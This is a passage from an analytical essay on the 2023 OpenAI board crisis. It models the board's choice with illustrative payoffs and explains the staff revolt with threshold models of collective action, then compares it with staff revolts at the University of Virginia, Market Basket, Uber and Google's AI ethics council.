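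Investors usually work more slowly because they cannot take back money they have already paid in and must wait until the company needs more. OpenAI would need more soon. Asplund calculated that it had raised about $13.3 billion on the way to its first $1 billion of annual revenue, while Uber had raised about $1.5 billion by the same point. Some of Microsoft's money also seems to have been outstanding. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a Semafor report from November 18, the day after the dismissal, whose headline put the amount OpenAI had received at "just a fraction" of Microsoft's $10 billion. Investors could, however, hurt the staff within days. By Monday, according to the same chapter, they were pulling out of purchases of employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero.

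OpenAI owned the rights to the models and code, so these should have been the board's strongest source of bargaining power. The board could deny the technology to employees who left, but not to Microsoft, if Nadella described the contract correctly. Windows Central quotes him as saying that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation, not just to serve the products". He added that Microsoft had the people, computing capacity and data. Asplund also lists rights to OpenAI's intellectual property among Microsoft's gains from investing. OpenAI had promised to exclude artificial general intelligence from its commercial licences, but it did not claim to have built any.

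Because OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft, departing employees could continue the same work there. The board could no longer keep them by threatening to cut off their access to the technology. OpenAI gave up this leverage when it granted the licence, well before the dispute over Sam Altman.

### The board's choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the licence matters. Suppose the directors score each possible outcome by how well it serves the mission, using these invented values:

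| Outcome | Value to the mission |
|---|---|
| The dismissal stands and the staff stay | 100 |
| The work stops altogether | 60 |
| The chief executive returns and a new board takes over | 30 |
| The staff move to a company with a licence to the technology and no mission duty | 10 |

These directors would rather the work stop than continue carelessly, and they give the lowest score to work that no mission board could delay.

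If the directors yield, they get 30. If they hold out, they get 100 if the staff stay and 10 if the staff leave for the other company. When the chance of the staff leaving is *q*, holding out is worth an average of 100 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q*, or 100 − 90*q*. At *q* = 0.5 that comes to 55, so the directors should hold out. It falls to 30 when *q* is 70/90, or about 0.78, and above that they should yield.

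Now suppose no other company has a licence, and the work would end if the staff left. Holding out is then worth 100 − 40*q*. Even if the staff are certain to go, that is 60, twice the value of yielding, so the directors should hold out at any *q*.

If another company offers to hire the staff, their threat to quit therefore becomes a threat to move the work elsewhere instead of ending it. An ordinary board has little reason to care about the difference, since its shareholders are left with an empty company either way, but for a board that serves a mission it can be decisive. Toner's argument that the mission might permit OpenAI's destruction did not extend to a transfer, which would have kept the risks she worried about and removed the board's control over them.

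The four directors did not all share these values. Sutskever disagreed with Toner, and if he scored OpenAI's destruction at 0, holding out was worth 100 − 100*q* to him even without Microsoft, so he should have yielded once *q* passed 0.7. Learning that the staff were likely to leave would then have been enough to change his mind.

The other side can also make yielding more attractive. OpenAI's settlement, for example, left D'Angelo on the board. If the directors scored such terms at 50 instead of 30, they should have accepted once *q* exceeded about 0.56.

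### Where the calculation is weak

The directors could see the signatures but could not observe *q*, and employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning. Most signatories would have done best if they never had to carry out the threat, because Altman would be back and the share sale could close, so there was good reason to suspect a bluff. By Monday, however, staying had also lost much of its appeal. Rajan and Zingales describe slowly vesting shares as a "glue" that binds employees to a firm, but the shares do this only while employees expect them to be worth something. With buyers withdrawing and investors discussing a value of zero, an engineer with $8 million on paper might have had little left to protect by staying under a new chief executive.

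The calculation also assumes that the staff all stay or all leave. Suppose the directors see a 10% chance that everyone stays, a 50% chance that half leave and a 40% chance that everyone leaves. If they value a half-staffed company at 55, holding out is worth 10 + 27.5 + 4, or 41.5, and they should refuse to resign. But if the departing half includes the people who know how to train the models, the remaining company might be worth only 15. Holding out is then worth 21.5, and the directors should yield. The directors therefore needed to know who would leave as well as how many, and a count of signatures was a poor guide to that.

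Delay could help either side. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, urgency gives subordinates more real authority because it leaves the superior little time to investigate. A company without settled leadership also loses customers. If four days of waiting cut the value of the best outcome from 100 to 80, the directors should yield at about 0.71 instead of 0.78. But the staff were under time pressure too, because the offer for their shares would soon expire. If the board could have waited several weeks, it would have learned how many signatories resigned.

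A board may also care about its reputation, because if it gives way once, the next group of employees will know that the method works. Directors who count this as a loss of 10 would value yielding at 20 and should hold out until *q* reaches about 0.89. This matters most to a board that expects to face the same staff again. OpenAI's departing directors did not expect to, though they may have cared about the example they set for boards elsewhere. Concern for their personal reputations could instead have led them to yield sooner than the mission required, since few people want to be remembered for destroying a company that investors had just priced at $86 billion.

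### Could Microsoft have absorbed the staff?

The result depends heavily on whether Microsoft could have hired everyone. It had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and Windows Central reported rumours that they would have worked in the San Francisco offices of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft already ran the computers that OpenAI used. Money was probably not an obstacle. If 700 people each held the $8 million that Asplund estimated for an engineer, replacing their stakes in full would have cost $5.6 billion, less than half of what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. This figure is very rough because senior staff held more and recent hires presumably held less.

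But Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff was never tested, and Nadella had strong reasons to sound confident, since he had customers to reassure and Microsoft's share price had fallen on the news of Altman's dismissal. Some employees might have preferred Google or a new startup. Competition authorities might also have objected. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Microsoft later had to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board because of antitrust concerns. Regulators take months to act, though, and by then the researchers would already have moved.

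If the plan had failed, the staff would probably have scattered among several rivals. The work would have continued more slowly and in more places, an outcome the directors might score at 40. Suppose they thought this was as likely as a successful move to Microsoft, which they score at 10. A walkout would then be worth 25 on average, and they should yield only if *q* exceeded about 0.93. If they gave the move no more than a one-in-three chance of success, a walkout would be worth at least 30, as much as yielding, and they would have no reason to yield even if they were certain the staff would leave.

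So the directors had about two days to judge whether another company could hire and house hundreds of people, and they were badly placed to do it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the nonprofit board was too far from daily work at OpenAI to sense how employees and Microsoft would react. But Sutskever worked among the staff and also misjudged how they would react.

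An estimate of the chance that a revolt would succeed would have been most useful to the directors before Friday's vote, when they could still leave Altman in place. Suppose they valued keeping him at 50, a dismissal that held at 100, and a dismissal that led to their own removal at 30. Dismissing him was then reasonable if they put the chance of a successful revolt below about 0.71. A board that puts the chance higher will keep the chief executive, and outsiders may never learn that it considered dismissing him.

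## Why employees act together against a board

To estimate the chance of a revolt, a board has to know why its employees would join one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter on "superstakeholders", says the main reason is their shares. Shares probably did motivate some of the people who signed the letter of November 2023, but they don't explain how about 700 people came to act at once, and some of the sworn evidence points to other motives.

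### The superstakeholder argument

The chapter builds on a 2017 theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy one and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike the pollution, but his shares alone will not decide the outcome, so he feels no responsibility for it and accepts the offer. Directors who want to stay in control then choose the polluting strategy themselves, before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". Their remedies all move power away from shareholders, to the board or to a single controlling owner.

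*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they shielded their boards from shareholders. Both companies paid scarce staff and computing suppliers partly in shares, which gave those who could cripple the companies a reason to want profit. On this view, a board protected from its shareholders is still vulnerable to pressure from its researchers and its cloud provider.

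OpenAI's directors had strong protection from shareholders, but investors with no vote could still put pressure on the board through the company's employees, by pulling out of purchases of the employees' shares. The chapter therefore overstates the directors' protection when it calls the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent".

The claim about pay is well supported. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI acknowledged under cross-examination that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, puts Microsoft's share of the reorganized company at about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors together hold 47%, and the OpenAI Foundation has the rest. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, give a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times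 the valuation in the share sale that the 2023 crisis interrupted.

Startups normally pay staff in shares, so OpenAI's unusual board did not create its superstakeholders. Ordinary startups have them too, but they cause the board little trouble because directors, investors and staff all want the shares to rise, and conflict appears when a board has a different goal.

The weakest step in the chapter's argument is the inference that employees who own shares want profit above all. According to the chapter, most employees have reason to resist a company's pursuit of profit, because the company can raise profits by holding down wages or cutting jobs. AI developers have little to fear from either, so on this account their shares give them a reason to favour profit and they have no reason to resist it. But OpenAI had tried to counter that incentive by requiring investors and employees alike to accept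 that the founding charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023). An employee who took that obligation seriously could still oppose the board if she thought the directors had misjudged what the charter required.

Employees could cripple OpenAI, but only if hundreds of them acted together. If one engineer quits over a dismissal, the board can hire a replacement. The chapter treats the staff as a single party with "immense leverage" but doesn't explain how they came to act together.

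### How a few signatures become hundreds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives the standard account of how people can come to act together. It covers choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make the same choice. Its main example is a riot, where the police are less likely to arrest any one person as the crowd grows. It also mentions strikes, because being one of only a few strikers is dangerous.

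Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he will. At that point, he begins to have more to gain than to lose by joining. Granovetter would expect untenured teachers, who are easier to dismiss, to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join.

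Although the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has joined by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. Then

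*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Under this rule, an outside job offer can be enough to make everybody sign. Suppose a company has 100 employees. Ten will sign a letter against the board whatever happens, and the other ninety will sign once at least twenty people have. Only the first ten sign, because *F*(10%) is 10%, and the board can ignore the letter. Then a rival offers everyone a job, which makes signing less risky, and the ninety now need only ten others to have signed. *F*(10%) rises to 100%, so everybody signs. A director looking at the names would surely think that employees' opinions of the board had changed, even though they hadn't.

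At OpenAI, the obvious candidates for who acted first were Brockman, who resigned on the Friday, and the senior managers who spent the weekend negotiating on Altman's side. The Guardian reported that once the letter was public, large numbers of employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. The posts put pressure on the directors and also showed undecided colleagues how many people had already committed themselves.

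Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, examine what happens when they don't. In their version, a person with threshold *T* joins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *L* is the percentage of the group already taking part and *m* sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. At exactly the threshold, the probability is one half. Take Granovetter's failed riot, with one person active, and set *m* at 0.2, one of the values they use. Each of the two people whose threshold is 2 now has about a 45% chance of joining at the next step. If either does, the gap that stopped the riot has closed.

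Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind made the outcome more predictable. It could also start a cascade in a group that had too few people willing to go first, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. A board with 770 employees therefore shouldn't be very reassured by the absence of a ringleader. The strength of the staff's shared interest is a better guide to what they will do.

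The model takes people's preferences as given. Granovetter notes that two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics, since a threshold sums up all of a person's reasons for and against joining in. An employee worried about the value of her shares and one worried about the company's mission could sign at the same moment.

### What one signature is worth

Money alone is a weak reason to sign a letter against the board. Suppose an employee holds $1 million in shares that will become worthless unless the board reverses its decision, and her signature raises the chance of a reversal by 0.1 percentage points. Her expected gain from signing is 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $1,000. Even 0.1 points is generous, because 770 signatures with the same effect would raise the chance by 77 points. If enough of her colleagues sign, her shares will also keep their value without her signature.

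She has to weigh that gain against the risk. Suppose she would forfeit $200,000 of unvested shares by leaving, and she thinks signing raises her chance of having to leave by two percentage points. The expected cost is $4,000, four times the gain, so someone who cared only about money would not sign. A bigger holding does not necessarily change the answer, because an employee with more shares to protect may also have more unvested shares to lose.

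A guaranteed job with replacement shares removes most of that cost, and $1,000 is then enough reason to act. Microsoft's offer may have fallen short of this. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that employees worried they would lose money by moving there. But the value of OpenAI's equity was already in doubt by Monday, so employees risked much less by signing then than they would have on Friday.

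Refusing to sign may even have become riskier than signing. If Altman returned, anyone who had refused would be working for him, among colleagues who knew it. When signing carries little risk, almost any motive is enough, including a wish not to stand out. So the enormous majority at OpenAI is weak evidence that the signatories felt strongly, and it gives very little indication of why they signed.

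### What the signatories said

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 as a witness for Musk. SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, which reproduces a Business Insider report, says she signed only because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She believed Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety. She understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

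Campbell reasoned much as a safety-minded director would have. She thought the worst outcome was for the staff to move to Microsoft, and she accepted Altman to prevent it. Microsoft's offer therefore put pressure on the signatories as well as the board, because it gave people who cared about safety a reason to join the revolt. Campbell had signed the letter demanding that the old directors resign, but she testified that she worried the new ones lacked "the same kind of safety experience," Piedmont Exedra reports.

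Sutskever, too, testified that he had signed to prevent a collapse. A researcher posting on X as Noam gave a similar reason at the time, writing that the staff were "united" and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". This may have been a sincere prediction, but it was also campaigning, since a public claim that everyone is united encourages undecided colleagues to join.

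In their letter, the signatories told the directors that they had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, drawing on unnamed sources close to the company and its board, describes the employees' "utter incredulity" and the minimal explanation they got. It attributes both to the board's haste. The directors expected Altman to muster enormous resources against them if he heard of the plan, so they acted as soon as they had a majority. They were probably right about Altman, but they could not prepare the staff while keeping the plan secret to stop him from organizing in advance.

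Unnamed employees spoke more openly about money. DailyAI, citing interviews by Business Insider, quotes one who thought Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee still in touch with staff called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Others did not want to join Microsoft, which one current employee described as the biggest and slowest of the large technology companies. Many had left similar companies to work at OpenAI and were relieved that they did not have to move to Microsoft.

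According to the same account, employees were ready to leave but meant to look for work at other AI startups. If so, they were bluffing about going to Microsoft together but not about quitting. The difference mattered to the directors, who had less to fear from a scattered staff than from one that moved together. The Irish Times reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, that the board was prepared to test the employees' willingness to quit. On this evidence, the test would have hurt OpenAI but might not have given Microsoft the ready-made laboratory that Nadella had promised.

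The Irish Times wrote that staff put increasing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. He held one of the board's four votes, which made him obviously valuable to the campaign, so his case is poor evidence of how colleagues treated ordinary engineers who had to decide whether to sign.

Both kinds of account are biased in predictable ways. Campbell and Sutskever spoke under penalty of perjury, which makes their accounts more credible, but they were explaining their conduct more than two years later and each gave a motive that reflects well on them. People talk about money more easily when their names aren't published, but the anonymous remarks about money reached DailyAI second-hand, and a few quotations cannot show how common a motive was among 700 people. The motives are also hard to separate because OpenAI's possible collapse in November 2023 threatened the employees' shares,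 their jobs and the mission all at once, so each gave them a reason to sign. A better test would be a case in which an employee's financial interest conflicts with her stated principles.

### Employees who organized for restraint

OpenAI's exit agreements included an unusual clause that barred former employees from criticizing the company. Anyone who broke it would lose their vested equity, according to Fortune (2024), which credits Vox. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him. Altman conceded that the clause should never have existed and said that the company had not taken back anyone's equity.

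Hilton's experience supports the superstakeholder argument, because the prospect of losing his shares kept him quiet. The same incentive did not keep Kokotajlo quiet, and Hilton himself later joined public appeals against the company.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to protect staff who raise concerns. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Employees who signed the letter for Altman's return did not face the same risk of retaliation once most of the company, including Murati, supported it.

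In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief that accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Campbell, Hilton and Kokotajlo were among them. Another, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. Fortune also reports that less than two weeks later, former employees joined the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and others in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, and shared it with OpenAI's nonprofit board.

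Markov's position is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that shareholders always want profit, because a single signature may put little money at risk. Suppose a former employee holds $1 million in shares, a victory for Musk would halve their value, and his name on the brief raises the chance of that victory by 0.1 percentage points. Signing then costs him an expected $500. If money is a weak reason to join a revolt when one person is unlikely to change the outcome, it is also a weak reason to stay out of a protest. Kokotajlo's choice is better evidence because he expected to lose his shares whatever anyone else did.

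Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter for restraint that had more than 1,100 employee signatures when it launched in July 2026. Many of the signers presumably held shares in the companies they worked for. Publishing the names together also solves the problem of Granovetter's failed riot, because nobody has to be the only person visibly taking part. With so many signatures, it is hard to argue that only a few former safety researchers want restraint, but the letter does not show how many signers would give up pay for it.

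Unlike the employees who revolted against OpenAI's board, the people behind the court brief had already left, so they had no work to withhold. Campbell testified that when OpenAI dissolved its teams for long-term safety, about half of her team left instead of taking other jobs in the company. Employees who leave over safety can speak more freely afterwards, but a board that later wants to put safety first will have fewer allies on the staff.

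The two groups also had opposite aims. In 2023 the staff demanded that the directors resign and reinstate the person they had dismissed. In 2025 the former employees wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the business, and they appealed to institutions that could enforce this. According to Latsonas, the attorneys general of California and Delaware raised the possibility of blocking the restructuring during prolonged negotiations, then agreed to a version that let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint and remove directors. It is unclear how much the former employees contributed to that result. They had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, but the court dismissed his claims.

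The supporters of the 2023 letter had advantages that a campaign for restraint will usually lack. They made one demand, which the board could meet with a single vote. The dismissed chief executive, the senior managers, the venture investors and Microsoft all wanted the same result, and Microsoft was offering jobs. Employees who refuse to work on an unsafe release would oppose most of those parties, and they would need an employer willing to replace their shares. If they could find one, 1,100 of them would have the same kind of bargaining power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, and a mission board would benefit from that power in a dispute over safety.

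## Staff revolts against boards in other organisations

OpenAI's staff had three advantages in November 2023: the investors also wanted Altman back, Microsoft was offering jobs, and the board had not explained the dismissal. One case cannot show which mattered. Staff have also turned against boards at a university, a supermarket chain, a ride-hailing company and Google. The supermarket chain is especially useful because its board dismissed the same chief executive twice, eleven years apart, and only the first dismissal failed. None of these boards was a mission board like OpenAI's, so the cases are better evidence of how revolts work than of what a board owes to its mission.

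### University of Virginia, 2012

On June 8, 2012, the University of Virginia's governing board, the Board of Visitors, asked the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign, and she agreed. The board gave no specific grounds to her, her senior colleagues or the faculty, according to a notice from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2012). Two days later, the board announced that she would leave on August 15, citing a "philosophical difference of opinion" (timeline in *University of Virginia board reinstates Sullivan as president*, Washington Examiner, 2012).

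The faculty senate objected the next day. Mass protests, votes of no confidence and talk of mass faculty departures followed, according to American School & University's *University of Virginia president is reinstated* (2012). Trustees of the UVa College Foundation, a fundraising body, wrote to the board. The governor threatened to dismiss every board member. According to Education Dive's *University of Virginia reinstates Teresa Sullivan as president*, he wanted "clarity", but that did not necessarily mean Sullivan's return. The board's choice for interim president then paused his contract talks until it voted again (AP, *U.Va. reinstates ousted president after outcry*, 2012), which left the board with fewer alternatives to reinstating Sullivan.

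At a 25-minute meeting on June 26, the board's fifteen voting members unanimously reinstated Sullivan. *Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Full Board of Visitors* (Harris, 2012) records that Heywood Fralin, who proposed the motion, told students, staff and alumni that this was not the time to back away from supporting the university financially. Helen Dragas, who chaired the board and whom many people saw as the instigator of the resignation, apologized. She said a detailed statement had come "too late" because personnel matters were confidential and the board had non-disparagement agreements with Sullivan. Fralin also apologized for not finding out whether three members would call a special meeting to discuss the resignation before it took effect.

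Professors had little teaching to withhold in June. The danger was presumably that some would not return in the autumn and that donors would stop giving. The board could also back down easily. Sullivan had not yet left, and her resignation took the form of an amendment to her employment contract, an amendment the board could rescind with one vote. OpenAI's staff demanded the directors' resignations as well as Altman's return. One member of Virginia's board, the vice rector Mark Kington, had resigned during the dispute, but the others did not have to give up their seats to reinstate Sullivan. Immediately after reinstating her, the board passed a motion of confidence in Dragas.

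### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and 25,000 employees in 2014, according to *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (Kochan, 2014). Two branches of the Demoulas family had fought over the company for decades. The most detailed account is in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), a decision by the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster in a later dispute. In June 2014 a relative who had supported the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, switched sides, which gave the branch of Arthur T.'s cousins a majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new board majority fired Arthur T. for failing to give the board information or meet with it when asked. He later admitted in court that he had not provided the information.

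Market Basket's board fired its chief executive on June 23 and hired two people to replace him, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder the Market Basket Strike*. The board lost the dispute even though it had the backing of the majority owners, a stated reason for the firing and successors ready to work.

Executives, store managers, clerks and warehouse workers protested together. Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling* (2026) reports that hundreds of warehouse staff and drivers refused to deliver fresh food. It says customers went elsewhere, some because the shelves were empty and others to support the workers. Many suppliers refused to fill orders. One director testified that all the stores eventually closed, but Boston 25 News describes stores that stayed open with very few customers. Laster found that the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars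 in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

In late August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5% of the company to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, which valued the whole company at about $3.2 billion. Suppose the cousins thought that holding out carried a 30% chance of bankruptcy, which would make their shares worthless, and a 70% chance of a full recovery, which would make them worth $1.6 billion. The shares were then worth 0.7 × $1.6 billion, or $1.12 billion, to them. The walkout lowered the company's value to every owner except Demoulas, because the staff would return to work for him. He could therefore offer a price that the cousins had good reason to accept.

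Demoulas still needed money for the purchase. Laster calls it in effect a leveraged buyout, meaning that borrowed money paid for it, and InsideLowell, a local news site, reports that the investment firm Blackstone financed about $500 million. If no lender had been willing, the staff could have ruined the company without getting Demoulas back.

Like OpenAI's staff, the workers had mixed motives. They spoke of their relationships with Demoulas and a good working environment, but also feared that new executives would cut their bonuses, according to NPR (2025). The revolt was also less spontaneous than it looked. One of his top executives testified that Demoulas had asked more than once whether store managers would lock their doors if the other side of the family fired him. Demoulas denies any involvement in the revolt, but Laster did not believe him.

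### The same company in 2025

After the buyout, Demoulas owned 28.4% of Market Basket and each of his sisters owned 20.4%. A trust for the siblings' children held the rest. Together the sisters controlled 61.2% but felt shut out of the business. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three outside directors on the five-member board.

At a meeting in August 2024, the outside directors gave Demoulas a list of requests. They wanted budgets, approval of building projects above $10 million and the chance to hear from other managers at board meetings. They also wanted a qualified successor who was not one of his children, and no celebration of the 2014 walkout. Laster found that Demoulas made no meaningful effort on any of these requests. A media campaign celebrating the walkout began five days after the meeting.

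In January 2025 the directors began to prepare for Demoulas's dismissal. One of them asked a friend of one of the sisters whether he would serve as interim chief executive. Two of them asked a recently retired executive whether the staff would walk out if anything happened to Demoulas, and he doubted it. In April, though, they heard from two people that Demoulas's senior managers were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Without telling the board, Demoulas also had the company pay staff $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014.

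The directors hired a law firm and three public relations firms, and drafted their announcements in advance. They formed a committee that excluded the one director they expected to warn Demoulas. On May 28 they suspended him with pay, along with his senior allies, his children and his brother-in-law. They told the press there were credible allegations of a planned walkout. According to WBUR (2025), company officials promised that pay and benefits would not change and that the profit-sharing plan, which had been disputed in earlier fights, would continue.

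Demoulas fought back, and his spokesperson's firm set up a website that attacked the directors and published their contact details, which led to death threats. Two suspended executives visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, and the company obtained an injunction against them. In *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025), two headquarters workers who supported Demoulas described the office as confusing and stressful. A column in the Boston Globe called for a boycott, but nothing like the shutdown of 2014 followed. One shopper told Boston 25 News that the chain was the cheapest and should just keep its prices low.

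The board fired Demoulas on September 9, after mediation failed, and asked the Delaware court to confirm that it had acted validly. On April 20, 2026, Laster ruled for the board. By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that the directors had the legal power to remove him. Demoulas had to prove that they had used it in bad faith to benefit his sisters, and he failed, so the business judgment rule protected the dismissal.

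*There's Only One Boss* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that good process often decides such cases and that strong financial results do not protect a chief executive. Laster did not say whether the dismissal was wise, writing that "only time will tell". Demoulas decided not to appeal, and the board promoted Chuck Casassa, who had started as a bagger in 1976, to president, according to CBS News' *Market Basket names new president after court upholds firing of former CEO*.

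The ruling came almost eleven months after the suspension. The 2014 revolt had overturned the previous board's decision in about nine weeks. If the staff had walked out again in the summer of 2025, the directors would probably have had to settle long before a judge could rule in their favour.

Why did the staff stay at work the second time? Several things had changed at once:

- Demoulas had little prospect of buying control. One director had privately valued the company at $4.8 billion or more, which would make the sisters' 61.2% worth at least $2.9 billion. In 2014 the sisters had bought alongside him. Now he would have had to buy from them, and the board said the company was not for sale.
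- The directors had suspended the people most likely to organize a walkout. In Granovetter's model, removing the few who would act first may stop a revolt that most of the staff would have joined.
- The promise on pay and profit-sharing removed one of the fears that workers had voiced in 2014.
- The board gave its reason on the day of the suspension, and the reason was a threat to the business that employed them.

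The retired executive may have been right that no walkout was coming. One director admitted that he had not checked the two warnings. In the law firm's later investigation, several employees said Demoulas's managers had encouraged a walkout, which supported the warnings, but the same firm represented the directors in the lawsuit. Laster had to decide only whether the directors' fear of a walkout was honest and rational, and he found that it was.

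### Two petitions without a walkout

Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded that he go, according to Jenkins (2017) in *Nobody Cares About Uber More*. He said in a statement that he had "accepted the investors' request to step aside", as quoted in BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*. The staff who objected were in the opposite situation from OpenAI's, because Uber's board could reinstate Kalanick only by defying the investors who had just forced him out.

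More than 1,100 Uber employees signed a letter asking the board to bring Travis Kalanick back in an operational role. They signed by logging in to a shared document with their company accounts, according to The Next Web's *What culture problem?* (2017). Techamper's *Some Uber employees are circulating a petition to get Travis Kalanick reinstated* (2017), a blog's copy of a news report, gives Uber's workforce as 15,000, so about 7% had signed, compared with about 96% at OpenAI. A separate petition asked staff to contact particular directors and former directors, including Arianna Huffington and Bill Gurley.

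Uber's staff disagreed about the petition to reinstate Travis Kalanick. One employee told BuzzFeed News that it was "ridiculous" because Kalanick had known about the company's cultural problems and ignored them (*Uber Employees Are Circulating A Petition To Reinstate Travis Kalanick*). Press accounts of the petition do not mention any threat to quit or stop work. Kalanick did not get his job back.

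Two years later, a petition at Google succeeded with even less pressure. In late March 2019, Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. The council was to meet four times that year and discuss matters such as military work and biased algorithms, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). On April 1, a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her views, which they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reports.

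Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 people outside the company signed, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins Google Scraps Controversial AI Ethics Board After Widespread* (2019). Another member resigned. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) notes that the inclusion of a drone company executive also revived worries about military uses of AI. On April 4, Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

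The signatories had no shares at risk in the dispute and did not ask for a change in Google's leadership. They could only withhold their approval, but an ethics council needs approval more than most bodies do, since it exists partly to reassure people. Google's managers also had reason to take staff anger seriously. An employee rebellion the year before had forced the company to retreat from a military contract (Bergen, 2019, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*).

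Google's staff wanted one member removed, but Google closed the whole council, whose remit included military work. Employees who care about ethics can therefore weaken outside oversight without meaning to. In this case they did not weaken it much, because the council could only give advice, which Google could have ignored.

### The cases compared

| Case | Board's legal position | Who mobilized | What they could withhold | Owners or funders | Result |
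|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, 2012 | Could end the president's contract; the governor threatened to dismiss the members | Faculty, students, alumni, donors | Future work, donations, public support | Donors protested; the governor demanded a clear decision | President reinstated after 16 days; one member had resigned, but the board was not replaced |
| Market Basket, 2014 | New majority, elected by owners of 50.5% | Managers, staff, customers, suppliers | Labour, deliveries, purchases | Majority against the staff; Demoulas and his sisters on the other side, with lenders | Majority sold; chief executive returned |
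| Market Basket, 2025–26 | Outside directors, elected by owners of 61.2%; court upheld the dismissal | Suspended executives and some supporters | Little, because most staff kept working | Majority behind the board | Dismissal stood |
| Uber, 2017 | Chief executive had resigned at shareholders' request | About 7% of staff | No reported threat to withhold anything | Five shareholders had forced him out | Petition failed |
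| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Advisory only; Google could close it | Nearly 2,500 staff and over 300 outsiders | Approval and goodwill | No reported part in the dispute | Council closed in about a week |

### Three possible conditions for success

A few chosen cases cannot establish a rule about when revolts succeed. These cases are well known because people protested loudly. A board that dismisses its chief executive without trouble gets less attention, and a board that decides against a dismissal for fear of a revolt may get none. The two Market Basket cases aren't independent, since the directors in 2025 had studied what went wrong in 2014. Three yes-or-no conditions can also combine in eight ways, and there are fewer than eight cases here. Still, a single clear exception can show that a condition is not always necessary, or not always enough.

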